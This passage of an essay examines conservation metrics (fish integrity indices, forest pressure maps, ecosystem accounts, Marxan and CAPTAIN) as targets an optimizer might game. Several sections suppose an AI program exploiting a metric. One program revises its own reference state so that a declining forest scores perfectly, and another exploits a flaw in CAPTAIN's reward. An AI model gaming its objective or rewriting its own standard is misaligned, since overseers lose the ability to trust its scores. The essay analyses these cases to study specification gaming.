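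An optimizer could also use the same list of metrics to work out how to raise the score. At Station 6, 36 of the 63 fish were omnivorous minnows. If someone netted out 30 of them and released two grass pickerel, a top predator, omnivores would fall to 17 percent of the fish and top predators would rise to 6 percent. Both metrics would go from 1 to 5 under the 1986 thresholds. Unless the smaller catch lowered the score by a point or two, the total would reach 40 and the stream's rating would rise from poor to fair, with no improvement in the water or the banks.

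Karr and colleagues wrote that the metrics are functions of a stream's integrity, but that "biotic integrity is not a function of the metrics." They compared the metrics to blood pressure readings, which are evidence of a person's health but do not constitute it. Removing minnows with a net is a case of causal Goodhart because it changes the metrics without changing the stream's condition.

### Forests scored by human pressure

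Nobody can survey every forest on Earth this way. The Forest Landscape Integrity Index, which an international team of scientists published in 2020, instead uses maps of human pressure. It adds together three things: the pressure from mapped infrastructure, farmland and recent tree loss; the effects, such as hunting, that the model assumes these have on nearby forest; and the loss of connections between forest patches. The score is

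(10 / 3) × (3 − total pressure),

where any total above 3 counts as 3. A forest with no pressure scores 10.

A forest with a total pressure of 1.5 scores 5. If farmers abandon the surrounding fields and trees grow back, the total might fall to 0.6, raising the score to 8. The score would still be 8 if a fungal disease killed most of the forest's frogs in the meantime, because the formula includes no data on wildlife.

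The decline can even happen because people leave. Scoville (2016) points out in *A Defense of Integrity as a Conservation Concept* that human involvement, such as controlled burning, is sometimes critical to maintaining integrity. Suppose families farm small plots and keep the surrounding woodland open by regularly burning it. If they leave, young trees will crowd the woodland and plants that need light will disappear, but the map will show fewer farms and a higher score.

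Mendez Angarita and colleagues reviewed the global maps of integrity on land and found that all of them rely to some extent on measures of human pressure. At least one of the maps they compared rated 73 percent of the world's land as valuable for conservation, but less than 1 percent had high integrity on every map. The exact figures depend partly on cutoffs that the researchers chose. They see the maps as complementary and want governments to use several together, but an agency that only wanted a good score could pick the map that rates its land highest.

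Pressure maps are least informative where the main threat comes from far away. A warming Arctic, for example, could lose much of its original character with little change in its intactness score. Trammell, Carlson and colleagues (2022) report in *Ecological integrity and conservation challenges in a rapidly changing Arctic* that an assessment found no measured direct or indirect impacts on 95 percent of Alaska. They argue that intactness gives managers only partial insight into integrity in such large, unbroken landscapes.

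### Whether ecosystems can have integrity

Rohwer and Marris (2021), in *Ecosystem integrity is neither real nor valuable*, think conservationists should abandon the concept. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Only something that forms a whole can have integrity.
2. Ecosystems change constantly, and even relationships between species that evolved together are fleeting on a geological scale.
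3. Ecosystems look like wholes only because human lives are short and historical records are shallow.
4. Ecosystems therefore do not have integrity.
5. People who appeal to integrity usually care about diversity, complexity or their cultural ties to a beloved landscape.
6. They should name those values and stop talking about integrity.

The evidence for the second premise is good. *Doubts about integrity and stability of ecosystems* quotes a paleontological study finding that few, if any, of today's land communities existed in their present form 10,000 years ago.

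The third premise is easier to dispute. Scoville accepts that communities of species are products of chance and always changing, but thinks centuries are a more suitable timescale for conservation than millennia. Over a few centuries, a community can persist well enough to serve as a standard. A newly arrived plant reduces the community's integrity if it displaces its neighbors, but not necessarily if it fits in. Similarly, English has changed almost beyond recognition in a thousand years, yet a sentence can still be ungrammatical today. Scoville concedes that there is no precise way to decide how much disruption is too much.

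In *Ecological integrity is both real and valuable*, Karr, Larson and Chu (2021) defend the concept on its record. Over four decades, it has led to methods for detecting where people have altered rivers, forests and coral reefs, on every continent except Antarctica. It is also an established goal in law, and they say it inspires the public. In *The concept of ecological integrity may have been useful*, Marris and Rohwer (2022) reply that usefulness does not make it real or morally valuable.

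Both sides are partly right. The fish surveys detect a real difference between a damaged stream and its reference sites, but they cannot show that the difference is bad, just as a thermometer can show that a soup is 20 degrees below boiling but not that it ought to boil. But the list of values in the fifth premise seems incomplete, because it omits the wildness that Elliot valued, which is neither diversity nor complexity and does not depend on anyone's cultural ties.

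If the fifth premise is correct, integrity is a proxy for several values at once. That is riskier in an optimization target than in a speech about rivers, because a program could sacrifice any of those values that its score doesn't measure.

### Whether health is more than a metaphor

The ecologist David Rapport, whose work Costanza and Mageau draw on, argued that ecosystems under very different kinds of stress show similar symptoms, such as losing nutrients and species. If so, a scientist could diagnose a sick lake much as a doctor diagnoses a patient.

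Robert Lackey, a fisheries scientist, objected that describing ecosystems as healthy can present a policy preference as a scientific finding. When a dam turns a river into a reservoir, people who fish for salmon and people who want electricity may disagree about whether the change is an improvement. A scientist who calls the river healthy and the reservoir sick has taken a side. Dale Jamieson accepted that the term "ecosystem health" might help persuade people but doubted that it could work as a technical term in environmental policy.

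Another critic, Glenn Suter, argued that ecosystems are not organisms and so cannot have health. Costanza replies that organisms and ecosystems are both complex living systems and share many properties, though not the ability to keep their internal conditions constant. He also grants that health implies a social goal, but considers this an advantage because environmental decisions always have some goal behind them.

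That concession answers Lackey only if people state the goal openly. Human medicine involves values too, but patients mostly agree that they want to breathe easily and walk without pain. A lake wants nothing, though Costanza and Mageau's measures might show that some conditions are good for the lake itself, and the people around it may disagree about what they want from it. Davis argues that measuring an ecosystem's health requires value judgments about which other ecosystems to compare it with. Data alone cannot settle whether to judge a reservoir as a damaged river or as a lake.

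### Holding an ecosystem still

The treaty's definition of integrity allows for natural variability, such as wet and dry years, but a lasting shift beyond the historical range would lower a forest's integrity. As the climate changed, a program that maximized integrity might therefore irrigate the forest, chill its streams, kill species that arrived from warmer regions and restock those that were dying out. With enough power, it could put the whole forest under a climate-controlled dome.

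Scoville would avoid this by treating history as a guide instead of a blueprint, and by giving it less weight where the climate has changed too much. This is sensible advice for a human manager, but an optimizer could exploit it. A program that could revise its own reference state might let a forest decline, then change the reference state to match and get a perfect score. People would have to keep control of the reference state and make any revisions themselves.

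The three scores in this table would lead a program to different places, and each is closest to a different part of environmental ethics.

| Target | A state that would score very high | Values it tracks best |
|---|---|---|
| Costanza's health index | A heavily fertilized ecosystem that recovers quickly, with species from anywhere | The land's capacity for self-renewal; some benefits to people |
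| Index of Biotic Integrity | A stream stocked and culled to match its reference sites | The integrity of the land community; the survival of regional species |
| Forest Landscape Integrity Index | A vast forest with no roads, farms or recent clearing, with or without animals | Wildness |

Resilience, unlike vigor, comes close to what Leopold meant by the health of land, which was its capacity to renew itself. A fertilized lake can be more vigorous without being better able to renew itself. The forest index is only a rough measure of wildness, because a forest that regrew after people left can score as high as one that nobody ever cleared. A forest also scores lower if people live in it, however much the place means to them.

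Only the fish index measures the condition of individual animals, through its metric for disease and deformities. That metric would improve whether sick fish were cured or killed before the survey.

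## Natural capital accounts and the dispute over substitution

Natural capital accounts treat an ecosystem as an asset that yields benefits to people. Like the scores for health and integrity, they measure the ecosystem's condition, but they also count the benefits people receive from it and sometimes put a price on them. A finance ministry can use that price to compare a marsh with a motorway, and an optimizer could use it to rank the motorway higher. Economists have disagreed since the 1970s about when replacing an ecosystem with something built leaves people as well off as before.

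### From hectares to money

The United Nations' *System of Environmental-Economic Accounting* (2021) sets the international standard for ecosystem accounting. It has five linked accounts, filled in here for an imaginary wood near a town.

| Account | Entry for the wood |
|---|---|
| Extent | 1,000 hectares of deciduous forest |
| Condition | 0.8, where 1 is the reference condition |
| Services in physical units | 20,000 visits and 2,000 cubic meters of timber a year |
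| Services in money | $100,000 for the visits and $100,000 for the timber |
| Asset value | $5 million |

The asset value is the total value of all future services, with later ones discounted more. At a discount rate of 4 percent, $200,000 a year forever is worth 200,000 / 0.04 = $5 million today. At 2 percent, the same wood is worth $10 million.

The prices are exchange values, meaning what a service sells for or would sell for if it had a market. For timber, accountants subtract the cost of labor and machinery to isolate the forest's contribution. For a service nobody sells, such as cleaner air, they might use the cost of getting the same benefit another way. Exchange values omit consumer surplus, the amount people would have paid above the price. If a visitor would pay $30 for a walk priced at $5, the account records $5. The money accounts also omit the value of a wood to people who never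 visit but are glad it exists, although the standard has a separate line for data on such feelings.

The United Nations Statistical Commission adopted the physical accounts as an international standard, but it recognized the chapters on monetary valuation only as principles for countries that choose to use them, and few do. UNCEEA's *Results of the 2025 Global Assessment of Environmental-Economic Accounting and Supporting Statistics* (2026), a survey by the UN's expert committee on the subject, found that 98 countries had compiled some kind of environmental account in the previous five years, most often for energy. Of these, 47 had accounts of ecosystem extent, 33 of condition, 34 of services in physical units and four of species. Only 18 had put a money value on services and 10 on ecosystems as assets.

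### Gross ecosystem product in Qinghai

China has gone further than most countries in reducing these accounts to one number. Gross ecosystem product, or GEP, is the total money value of the final goods and services that ecosystems provide in an area, as Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Gross ecosystem product (GEP)*, define it. Ouyang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Using gross ecosystem product (GEP) to value nature in decision making*, calculated it for Qinghai, a province on the Tibetan Plateau where the Yellow, Yangtze and Mekong rivers rise. Their formula is

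GEP = Σ(γ × p × q),

where q is the quantity of each service, p is its price and γ is the share of the value that nature contributed. The table groups their results, in billions of yuan. The last column uses 2015 prices throughout.

| Service | 2000 | 2015 | Change at constant prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water for hydropower | 11.3 | 48.8 | +37.5 |
| Water for other uses | 36.5 | 57.9 | +7.0 |
| Tourism | 3.0 | 21.6 | +17.4 |
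| Farm, forest and fishery products | 2.5 | 13.1 | +9.7 |
| Regulating services, such as preventing sandstorms | 28.3 | 43.9 | +3.9 |
| Total | 81.5 | 185.4 | +75.5 |

GEP rose by 127.5 percent at current prices and 68.8 percent at constant prices. Ouyang and colleagues credit large investments in restoring grasslands and forests, but the breakdown gives this little support. Regulating services, which restoration should improve most directly, accounted for only 5 percent of the growth at constant prices. Half of the growth came from hydropower, mainly because more dams were operating downstream. The volume of water the province supplied fell by 13 percent. Restoration may have prevented a larger fall, but one cannot tell from the totals.

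For hydropower and tourism, the researchers lacked the data to separate nature's contribution from that of dams and hotels, so they credited nature with the full value, which they acknowledge overstates the result. Snow leopards, wild yaks and Tibetan antelope also live in Qinghai, but the calculation does not include their population sizes.

The figures are more convincing as an argument for having downstream users help pay to protect the headwaters, since about 70 percent of Qinghai's GEP benefited people elsewhere, mostly in richer provinces.

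### Inclusive wealth and two kinds of sustainability

GEP measures a yearly flow, so overgrazing a pasture can raise it for a while. Inclusive wealth is meant to catch this by measuring stocks. It adds up a country's made capital, such as roads and machines; its human capital, such as skills and health; and its natural capital. Each unit has an accounting price equal to what one more unit would contribute to human well-being, now and in the future. If prices are p and stocks are K, a small change in wealth is

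change in wealth = Σ(p × change in K).

In theory, a positive sum means that well-being across present and future generations has risen. A country that fells a forest to build a port passes the test if the port adds more to the sum than the loss of the forest subtracts.

Weak sustainability requires only that this total never falls. The economist Robert Solow showed in 1974 that an economy with a limited supply of a resource such as oil could keep consumption constant forever if made capital could replace the resource well enough. In 1977 John Hartwick worked out that the economy would have to invest all the rent from the resource, its price minus the cost of extraction, in made capital. A country that spends $30 to pump a barrel of oil and sells it for $70 would have to invest $40. Solow did not think that everything was replaceable, and later wrote that it makes sense to preserve places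 like Yosemite for their own sake.

Strong sustainability also requires that natural capital itself not decline. Herman Daly, its best-known defender, argued that human-made and natural capital are usually complements, since extra fishing boats are useless when there are no fish. Eric Neumayer, in *Weak versus Strong Sustainability* (1999), distinguishes two versions of the requirement. One keeps the total value of natural capital constant, so a country could drain a marsh if it planted a sufficiently valuable forest. The other protects the physical stock of particular kinds of natural capital, so the forest would not make up for the marsh. He also argues that science cannot refute either weak or strong sustainability, because both depend on what future people will be able to replace and what they will want.

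### How much made capital would replace half of nature

Suppose welfare W depends on made capital M and natural capital N, with equal weights:

W = (½M^((σ−1)/σ) + ½N^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one kind of capital replaces the other. At σ = 1 the formula is undefined, so economists use its limit, the square root of M × N. Both stocks start at 1, so W does too. The table shows how much made capital people would need to stay as well off after losing some of nature.

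| Elasticity | 10% of nature lost | 50% lost | 90% lost | All lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 1.10 | 1.50 | 1.90 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 1.67 | 2.84 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 1.11 | 2.00 | 10.00 | No amount is enough |
| 0.5 | 1.13 | No amount is enough | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula becomes W = 1 / (½/M + ½/N). If N falls to ½, the term ½/N equals 1. Any finite amount of made capital, however large, adds something to the denominator, so W stays below 1.

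Weak sustainability is therefore a demanding rule if the elasticity of substitution is low, because the accounting prices of natural capital should rise sharply as nature shrinks. In practice, the dispute is about whether anyone can know those prices in time.

*Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (2026) proposes that any good index should limit substitution. The lower one component falls, the more of another it should take to make up for a further loss. A country that scores 1 on one indicator and 0 on another would then rank below a country that scores 0.5 on both, although their averages are equal. This condition is sensible but weaker than strong sustainability, because an index with an elasticity of substitution of 2 meets it and still allows a fourfold increase in made capital to replace all of nature.

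### Evidence on the elasticity

Economists have estimated the elasticity of substitution indirectly, from how much more people will pay for nature as they get richer. If market goods substitute poorly for a clean river, people should become willing to pay much more for the river as their supply of market goods grows. Under the formula above, the elasticity of substitution is 1 divided by the income elasticity of willingness to pay.

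*Global evidence on the income elasticity of willingness to pay* (Drupp, Turk and colleagues, 2023) collects 735 estimates from 396 studies that asked people what they would pay for ecosystem services. A 10 percent higher income was associated with about 6 percent higher willingness to pay. That implies an elasticity of substitution between ecosystem services and human-made goods of about 1.7, with a likely range of 1.4 to 2. The elasticity was about 2.5 for water purification and 1.1 for spiritual and religious values, so people seem to find human-made goods a better substitute for the former than for the latter.

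Taken literally, an elasticity of 1.7 means that 72 percent more made capital would fully compensate people for losing half of nature, and that nearly six times the present level would compensate them for losing all of it. The second figure is not believable, because the people in these studies were valuing particular improvements or losses while the rest of nature continued to supply their air and food. The formula also assumes that the elasticity stays the same however little nature remains, which the surveys cannot test. The surveys measure what people want, not whether farms can function without insects.

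The estimate still matters for ordinary decisions. As market goods become more plentiful and ecosystem services do not, each unit of those services becomes more valuable. Drupp, Turk and colleagues put the increase at about 1.7 percent a year. Including it would raise the World Bank's valuation of forests' non-timber services by about 40 percent. Drupp, Hänsel and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for the increasing benefits from scarce ecosystems*, want governments to make a similar adjustment in all cost-benefit analyses.

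### Why marginal prices mislead about large losses

A marginal price is the value of one more or one less unit, given the current amount. In the example above, natural capital starts with a marginal price of 1. Multiplying that price by the amount lost gives the top row of the table. For a 10 percent loss, this is nearly right at any of the elasticities, because all the answers lie between 1.10 and 1.13. Small losses therefore provide almost no evidence about which row describes the real world. For a 50 percent loss, the same calculation gives only half of the extra made capital that people would need at an elasticity of 1, and at an elasticity of 0.5 no amount would be enough.

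The most famous calculation of this kind was published in 1997 by Robert Costanza, who also devised the ecosystem health index, and his colleagues. They estimated that the world's ecosystems provide services worth $16 trillion to $54 trillion a year, with an average of $33 trillion. To get these figures, they took per-hectare values for 17 kinds of service from earlier studies and multiplied them by the area of each type of ecosystem. Global gross national product was then about $18 trillion a year.

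The economist Michael Toman objected in 1998 that the total does not describe any choice people could face. It cannot be what they would pay to keep all ecosystems, because they cannot pay more than they have, and it cannot be the compensation they would need for losing them, because no sum would help people without air or food. Toman called the figure "a serious underestimate of infinity." Costanza and colleagues had themselves written that the total value was in one sense infinite, and that they had built their estimate from marginal values. They hoped it would draw attention to services that policymakers were treating as free. It did, but it could still be wrong as a price, and an optimizer that used it as one would give up every ecosystem on Earth for $34 trillion a year.

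*The Economics of Biodiversity* (2021), a review that Partha Dasgupta led for the British Treasury, makes the best-known case for accounting despite these problems. Gross domestic product does not subtract the depreciation of a country's assets, so a government can deplete its forests and fisheries and report only growth. Dasgupta cites estimates that between 1992 and 2014 the world's produced capital per person doubled while natural capital per person fell by nearly 40 percent. He wants countries to judge their progress by inclusive wealth.

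Where damage could push an ecosystem past a point of no return, Dasgupta often prefers to limit quantities directly rather than rely on prices, for example by banning fishing in part of the sea. He also accepts that many people see nature as sacred or valuable in itself, and that a price based on human benefits does not settle what they are owed.

### What would maximize the accounts

If a program's only target were the total money value of a country's ecosystem services, location would count as much as ecology. The United Nations' *Ecosystem Accounting* explains that benefits depend on where ecosystems lie in relation to the people who use them. A wood beside a city gets more visitors than an identical wood in the mountains, and rich visitors would raise its value further. Drupp, Turk and colleagues estimate that, on average, people with ten times the income would pay about four times as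 much for the same service. The program would therefore favor parks near wealthy suburbs over remote forests, unless a river or the wind carried the forests' benefits to a large population, as in Qinghai. It could also record a gain by building a new suburb next to an old wood, without planting anything.

The program would gain little by keeping species that provide no priced service. The United Nations does not count biodiversity as a service in its standard, and warns that supplies of crops or timber may well rise as biodiversity declines. It also says that diversity helps ecosystems survive shocks and may supply future medicines, benefits that should appear in the asset account. But discounting reduces the present value of those benefits. At 4 percent a year, a drug worth $1 billion in a century is worth about $20 million today. A fast-growing plantation could easily be valued more highly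 than the wild forest where the drug's source grows.

Pollution can also raise the total. The standard counts air filtration as the quantity of pollutants that vegetation absorbs, and trees can absorb only what reaches them. Recorded removal of sulfur dioxide in Qinghai rose almost fivefold between 2000 and 2015. Healthier vegetation and dirtier air may each explain some of that increase. A program could raise its total by putting a smelter upwind of a forest, as long as the fumes did not do too much damage to the trees or the forest's other services.

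It could also benefit from scarcity. In the example with two kinds of capital, the marginal price of nature is (M/N)^(1/σ), and its account value is that price times N. Suppose half of nature disappears and made capital stays at 1.

| Elasticity | Price of nature | Account value of nature | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loss | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
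| 0.5 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.67 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the account value doubles even though no amount of made capital could compensate people for the loss. Ouyang and colleagues concede that in such accounts, as in gross domestic product, the recorded value of a good can rise as its supply falls if people cannot easily do without it. The average elasticity from the surveys suggests that destroying nature indiscriminately would lower the total, but a program could look for individual services whose shortage would raise it, such as drinking water in a dry region.

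Holding prices constant removes this reward, and Ouyang and colleagues report results at both constant and current prices. The United Nations does not yet recommend using constant prices in official ecosystem accounts, because most of the prices cannot be observed. It suggests adjusting for general inflation instead, but a rise in the price of one scarce service would still increase the total.

### The accountants' replies

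Under the standard's own guidance, this program would be a misuse of it. The standard says that money values are unsuitable for some decisions and work best for small changes. For large changes, such as the permanent loss of a water source, it recommends that analysts compare the physical stock with the relevant thresholds. It also recommends that any country publishing money accounts publish the extent and condition accounts too, partly because physical data can inform people who value nature for its own sake. It adds that the different kinds of value cannot be summed into one total.

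This is a good answer to the charge that accountants reduce nature to money, because a minister can see from the physical accounts that a wetland's condition is falling even as its monetary value rises. But a program whose target is the money total would respond to the physical accounts only if they were part of its target or limited what it could do.

Paul Ekins and colleagues try to set such limits with the concept of critical natural capital, meaning natural capital that performs important functions nothing else can replace, such as a stable climate or the ozone layer. They would have scientists set a physical standard for each function, then report the gap between the standard and the present state in tons or hectares. Financial gains elsewhere could not close this gap, which would remove the worst trades from the accounts, but someone must still decide which functions are critical and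 how much of each is enough. Many rare species would probably remain unprotected, because their functions are small or also performed by other species.

### Which values the accounts track

The money accounts come closest to measuring nature's value in people's lives, but they capture only part of it. The standard has a category for spiritual, artistic and symbolic services, so a sacred forest can appear in the accounts. Its exchange value would still reflect little of what the forest means to a community that regards it as an ancestor and would refuse to sell it at any price.

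For the forest that a mining company clears and rebuilds, the accounts would record lost services while the forest was gone. Once the same services resumed, the asset would return to its old value, so Elliot's objection that the copy lacks the original's history would not affect the total. Rolston's lineages would count only if people used them or might use them. Leopold doubted that more than 5 percent of Wisconsin's native species had any economic use, which suggests that a maximizer might consider most of them disposable, although some of the rest maintain the soil and water.

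Sentientists would object to what the accounts count as a benefit. The grass that cattle eat is an ecosystem service, and the money accounts record its contribution to the farmer's output but not how the cattle feel.

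## Software that already optimizes conservation goals

Conservation agencies already use software that optimizes measures of biodiversity. The usual task, called systematic conservation planning, is to choose the least costly set of sites to protect that meets a stated target for every species.

### Four sites and five species

Suppose an agency wants each of five species to live in at least one protected site.

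| Site | Species | Cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Marsh | Frog, heron, newt | 5 |
| Wood | Heron, owl | 3 |
| Pond | Frog, newt | 2 |
| Meadow | Orchid | 1 |

The plan must include the wood and the meadow, because the owl and the orchid live nowhere else. The wood also covers the heron, and the pond covers the frog and the newt for $2 million. The best plan therefore combines the wood, the meadow and the pond for $6 million, and leaves out the marsh even though it has the most species. An agency that started with the marsh for that reason would spend $9 million to cover the same five species.

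Four sites allow only 16 combinations, so anyone can check them all. For a map of Madagascar with 22,394 squares, the number of combinations has more than 6,700 digits, so planners often use programs that look for a good plan without checking every combination.

Marxan, which Ian Ball and Hugh Possingham developed at the University of Queensland, is a widely used program of this kind. It looks for the plan with the lowest total of three terms, which *Integrated conservation of linear heritage landscapes from a biocultural diversity perspective* gives as the cost of the sites, the penalties for missed targets and a charge for long boundaries. Once a species meets its target, protecting more of it does not lower the total. Marxan repeatedly adds or drops a site and keeps any change that lowers the total. Early in the search it also accepts some changes that raise it, so that it doesn't get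 stuck on a mediocre plan. If the penalty is only $1.25 million per missing species, dropping the wood saves $3 million and adds $2.5 million in penalties, so the program would drop the wood and miss the targets for the heron and the owl. *Development by Design in Colombia* cautions that Marxan is sensitive to its settings and that experts need to review its plans.

Zonation works in the opposite direction, starting with every site protected and removing the least needed one at each step. *Evaluating β Diversity as a Surrogate for Species Representation at Fine Scale* describes a version meant to retain at least a small core of occurrences for each species. In the example, this version would remove the marsh first, because all of the marsh's species also live elsewhere. The order of removal ranks the whole landscape, and an agency can cut off the ranking at whatever area it can afford.

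### Planning for birds and counting beetles

Suppose the marsh also has a rare beetle that nobody has recorded. The best plan for the five known species leaves it unprotected. To find out how much such gaps matter, researchers take a region where surveyors have recorded several groups and plan as if they knew about only one, called the surrogate. They might choose the sites that cover the most bird species, for example, and then count the beetle species in those sites. They score the result with the species accumulation index, which *The role of rarity as a surrogate of marine fish species representation* defines as

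SAI = (S − R) / (O − R),

where S is the number of beetle species in the chosen sites, R is the average number in the same number of random sites, and O is the highest number possible. If random sites cover 60 beetle species, the bird sites cover 66 and the best sites cover 110, the index is 6/50 = 0.12. A negative index means that the surrogate did worse than random choice.

In practice, surrogates help only a little. *Predicted rarity‐weighted richness, a new tool to prioritize sites for species representation* cites a review of 575 tests by Rodrigues and Brooks, in which surrogates did better than random choice in 59 percent of cases and the median index was 0.12, the same as in the beetle example. *A review of selection-based tests of abiotic surrogates for species representation*, by Beier, Sutcliffe and colleagues, covers 622 tests in 19 areas of surrogates based on features such as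 terrain and climate instead of species. These surrogates did better than random choice in 43 percent of tests. The average improvement was about 8 percent overall and 21 percent for plants.

Correlations between groups are also weak. Tälle, Ranius and Öckinger (2023) synthesized 34 reviews in *The usefulness of surrogates in biodiversity conservation* and found that the diversity of indicator species explained on average only 13 percent of the diversity of other species. The relationship was stronger across large regions than at single sites.

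Whether a surrogate seems effective can depend on how researchers measure success. Grantham, Pressey and colleagues compared five methods of measuring it in *Effectiveness of Biodiversity Surrogates for Conservation Planning*. One is the percentage of its target that the median species achieves, and another is the percentage of species that meet their targets in full. A plan that gives every species nine-tenths of its target would score 90 percent on the first and zero on the second.

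A proxy with an index near zero could still improve on many real networks of protected areas, which are concentrated on infertile land that people have little use for. Random choice would avoid that bias. Some proxies do much better than the median. In Spain, for example, the index for birds was 0.63 when researchers used bird surveys from only 10 percent of sites to predict which other sites had many rare birds.

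These tests are the closest thing to a controlled experiment on optimizing a biodiversity proxy, because they measure the goal separately and compare the results with a random baseline. They suggest that choosing sites for one group of species helps other groups more often than not, though usually only a little. But they can't show what strong optimization would do, because the program can only choose sites, not change what is in them. A program that picks sites for birds can't drain a marsh where beetles live to create more bird habitat, or introduce birds from another continent. The tests also measure only whether a species occurs in the chosen sites, not whether it would survive there.

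### Programs that learn by managing simulations

Marxan and Zonation plan from a single snapshot of the landscape. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, can produce a policy that responds as conditions change. An early paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions* (Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues, 2021), trained a program to set yearly quotas for a simulated fishery, with the catch as its reward. The best policy for this problem, which is already known, is to stop fishing when the stock is below a certain level and catch any surplus above it. The program had no model of how the fish reproduced, but over 100 simulations its total reward was indistinguishable from the best possible. It left slightly more fish in the sea than the best policy would.

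Lapeyrolerie and colleagues also simulated an ecosystem that slowly deteriorates until it passes a tipping point and collapses. The reward was the benefit from the ecosystem minus the cost of conservation, and doubling the effort in any year quadrupled the cost. A simple rule that exactly offset each year's deterioration left the ecosystem so close to the tipping point that chance events eventually pushed it over in most simulations. The trained program made large conservation efforts at first, kept the ecosystem further from the tipping point and overtook the rule after about 200 steps. In 3 of 100 simulations, the ecosystem declined so far that the program stopped trying to rescue it. That may have been the best choice under its reward, but someone who thinks an ecosystem has a good of its own might want to keep trying.

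The program CAPTAIN applies the method to protected areas. *Improving biodiversity protection through artificial intelligence* (Silvestro, Goria and colleagues, 2022) describes simulated landscapes in which individual organisms of many species die, spread and replace one another while human disturbance increases and the climate changes. At each step, the program can spend part of a fixed budget on protecting one block of land. Protection keeps disturbance low but does not stop climate change. In the main version, the reward counts all surviving species equally. The researchers trained the program by making random changes to its neural network, running a full simulation with each variant and moving the network toward the variants that received higher rewards.

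Over 250 test simulations, CAPTAIN saved an average of 26 percent more species than random choice when it had a full survey at every step. With simpler, less accurate surveys of the kind volunteers might produce, it still saved 24.9 percent more.

Silvestro and colleagues then compared CAPTAIN with Marxan on equal budgets. When both programs chose all their sites at once, CAPTAIN did better in 64 percent of simulations. When both added one site per step, it did better in 77.2 percent and reduced species loss by an average of 18.5 percent. CAPTAIN had some advantage in these simulations because it had trained on similar ones and because Marxan normally minimizes the cost of meeting targets, not the number of extinctions. But CAPTAIN also did better on 50 versions of a data set covering 1,517 tree species that grow only in Madagascar. It protected at least a tenth of every species' range in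 68 percent of the versions, while Marxan did so in at most 2 percent. This test only placed sites on a map, so it does not show that more trees would survive.

### Changing the reward

Silvestro and colleagues also trained CAPTAIN to maximize the area it protected. By buying the cheapest land, it protected 27.6 percent more cells than random choice did, but it lost an average of 13.6 percent more species. A version rewarded for saving commercially valuable species, such as timber trees, lost only 10.9 percent fewer species than random choice. Results varied so much among simulations that neither version differed significantly from random choice in the number of species lost. The experiment is therefore better evidence that protected area is a useless proxy for species survival than that it is a harmful one. Real protected areas could do worse than simulated ones because legally protected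 land may lack the staff and money to manage it, as *Reflections from the Workshop on AI-Assisted Decision Making for Conservation* (Xu, Rolf and colleagues, 2023) points out.

A newer version of CAPTAIN chooses land to restore. Silvestro, Goria and colleagues (2026), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Optimize Ecological Restoration for Climate and Biodiversity*, gave it five mixtures of rewards for storing carbon and helping threatened species, with the same reward for low cost in each. When only carbon and cost counted, extinction risk fell for 30 percent of species. When biodiversity had at least a quarter of carbon's weight, it fell for 71 to 76 percent. If these figures are right, adding a neglected value to a target can help a great deal even if its weight is small.

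Other researchers have recently tried to improve the optimizer instead of the reward. In *Beyond Expected Value*, Quintero Ossa, Silvestro and colleagues (2026) tested CAPTAIN on data for 583 marine species around New Zealand. They replaced its original training method with one that gives credit to individual decisions. They also tried distributional reinforcement learning, which estimates the whole range of possible results instead of only the average. One distributional version trained only on the worst quarter of its simulations, to try to avoid disasters.

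| Plan | Threatened species | Near-threatened species | Hours of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 102 | 86 | – |
| Original method, 1,000 cells per step | 27 | 24 | – |
| Original method, 50 cells per step | 11 | 27 | 58 |
| New method, 50 cells per step | 15 | 38 | 19 |
| Distributional method, 50 cells per step | 15 | 28 | 43 |
| Distributional method, worst quarter only | 15 | 20 | 55 |

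Quintero Ossa and colleagues conclude that smaller steps explain most of the improvement, and that the main advantage of the new method is faster training. Training on the worst cases did not reduce the number of threatened species. The simulated disturbances were so mild that ten different random patterns gave identical species counts, so there were no worse outcomes to avoid. Each row comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance. The counts are also projections from the same habitat model that guided the program, so they could not reveal an error in that model.

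### Who chooses the objective

In *Power and Accountability in Reinforcement Learning Applications to Environmental Policy*, Chapman, Scoville and colleagues (2022) argue that whoever defines the reward, the available actions and the simulated world has power over the resulting policy. If a fishery simulation contains only the number of fish, a program trained on it cannot account for the seabirds that eat them. If the program can only set a yearly quota, it cannot close one bay while the fish spawn. Chapman and colleagues worry that technology companies could gain this power without being elected. They also ask who would be responsible if a fish stock collapsed under a policy that nobody could explain.

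Human planners simplify too. *Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions* (Chapman, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes a long effort to manage a dam on the Tallapoosa River in the United States. The planners had to reduce the river's many species, its recreational uses and the dam's revenue to three possible states and four schedules for releasing water. Reinforcement learning could handle a more detailed description, but someone would still have to decide what to include and how much each interest should count.

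### Whether any program has exploited a flaw

None of these studies shows a program exploiting a flaw in its biodiversity objective to raise its score in a way its designers did not intend. CAPTAIN's area reward comes closest, but Silvestro and colleagues used it to study trade-offs, and buying cheap land is an obvious way to protect a larger area. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues warn that a badly chosen reward could cause damage, but their experiments contain no example.

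This is only weak evidence that the objectives are safe. The programs can choose cells or set quotas, but they cannot breed animals, move species or edit the data. Some are also poor optimizers. In *RL-Driven Sustainable Land-Use Allocation for the Lake Malawi Basin* (2026), a trained program increased ecosystem service value by only about 66 percent as much as a simple method that took the best available step each time.

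CAPTAIN's restoration reward seems to have a flaw that a program could exploit. For each species, it measures the share of the population that lives inside restored cells. Suppose a tree species has 1,000 trees, and 300 of them are in a cell that people have barely disturbed. Selecting that cell raises the share from 0 to 30 percent without adding a tree. Restoring a badly damaged cell where 100 new trees could grow would raise it to only 9 percent, and would usually cost more. The researchers' measure of extinction risk has a similar weakness, because a species' risk can fall when more of its range lies inside restored cells, even if its population does not grow. The figure of 71 to 76 percent may therefore overstate the benefit. Some of the recovery was real, since even the version with no reward for carbon increased the carbon stored in plants, and counting the trees each species gained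 would show how much.

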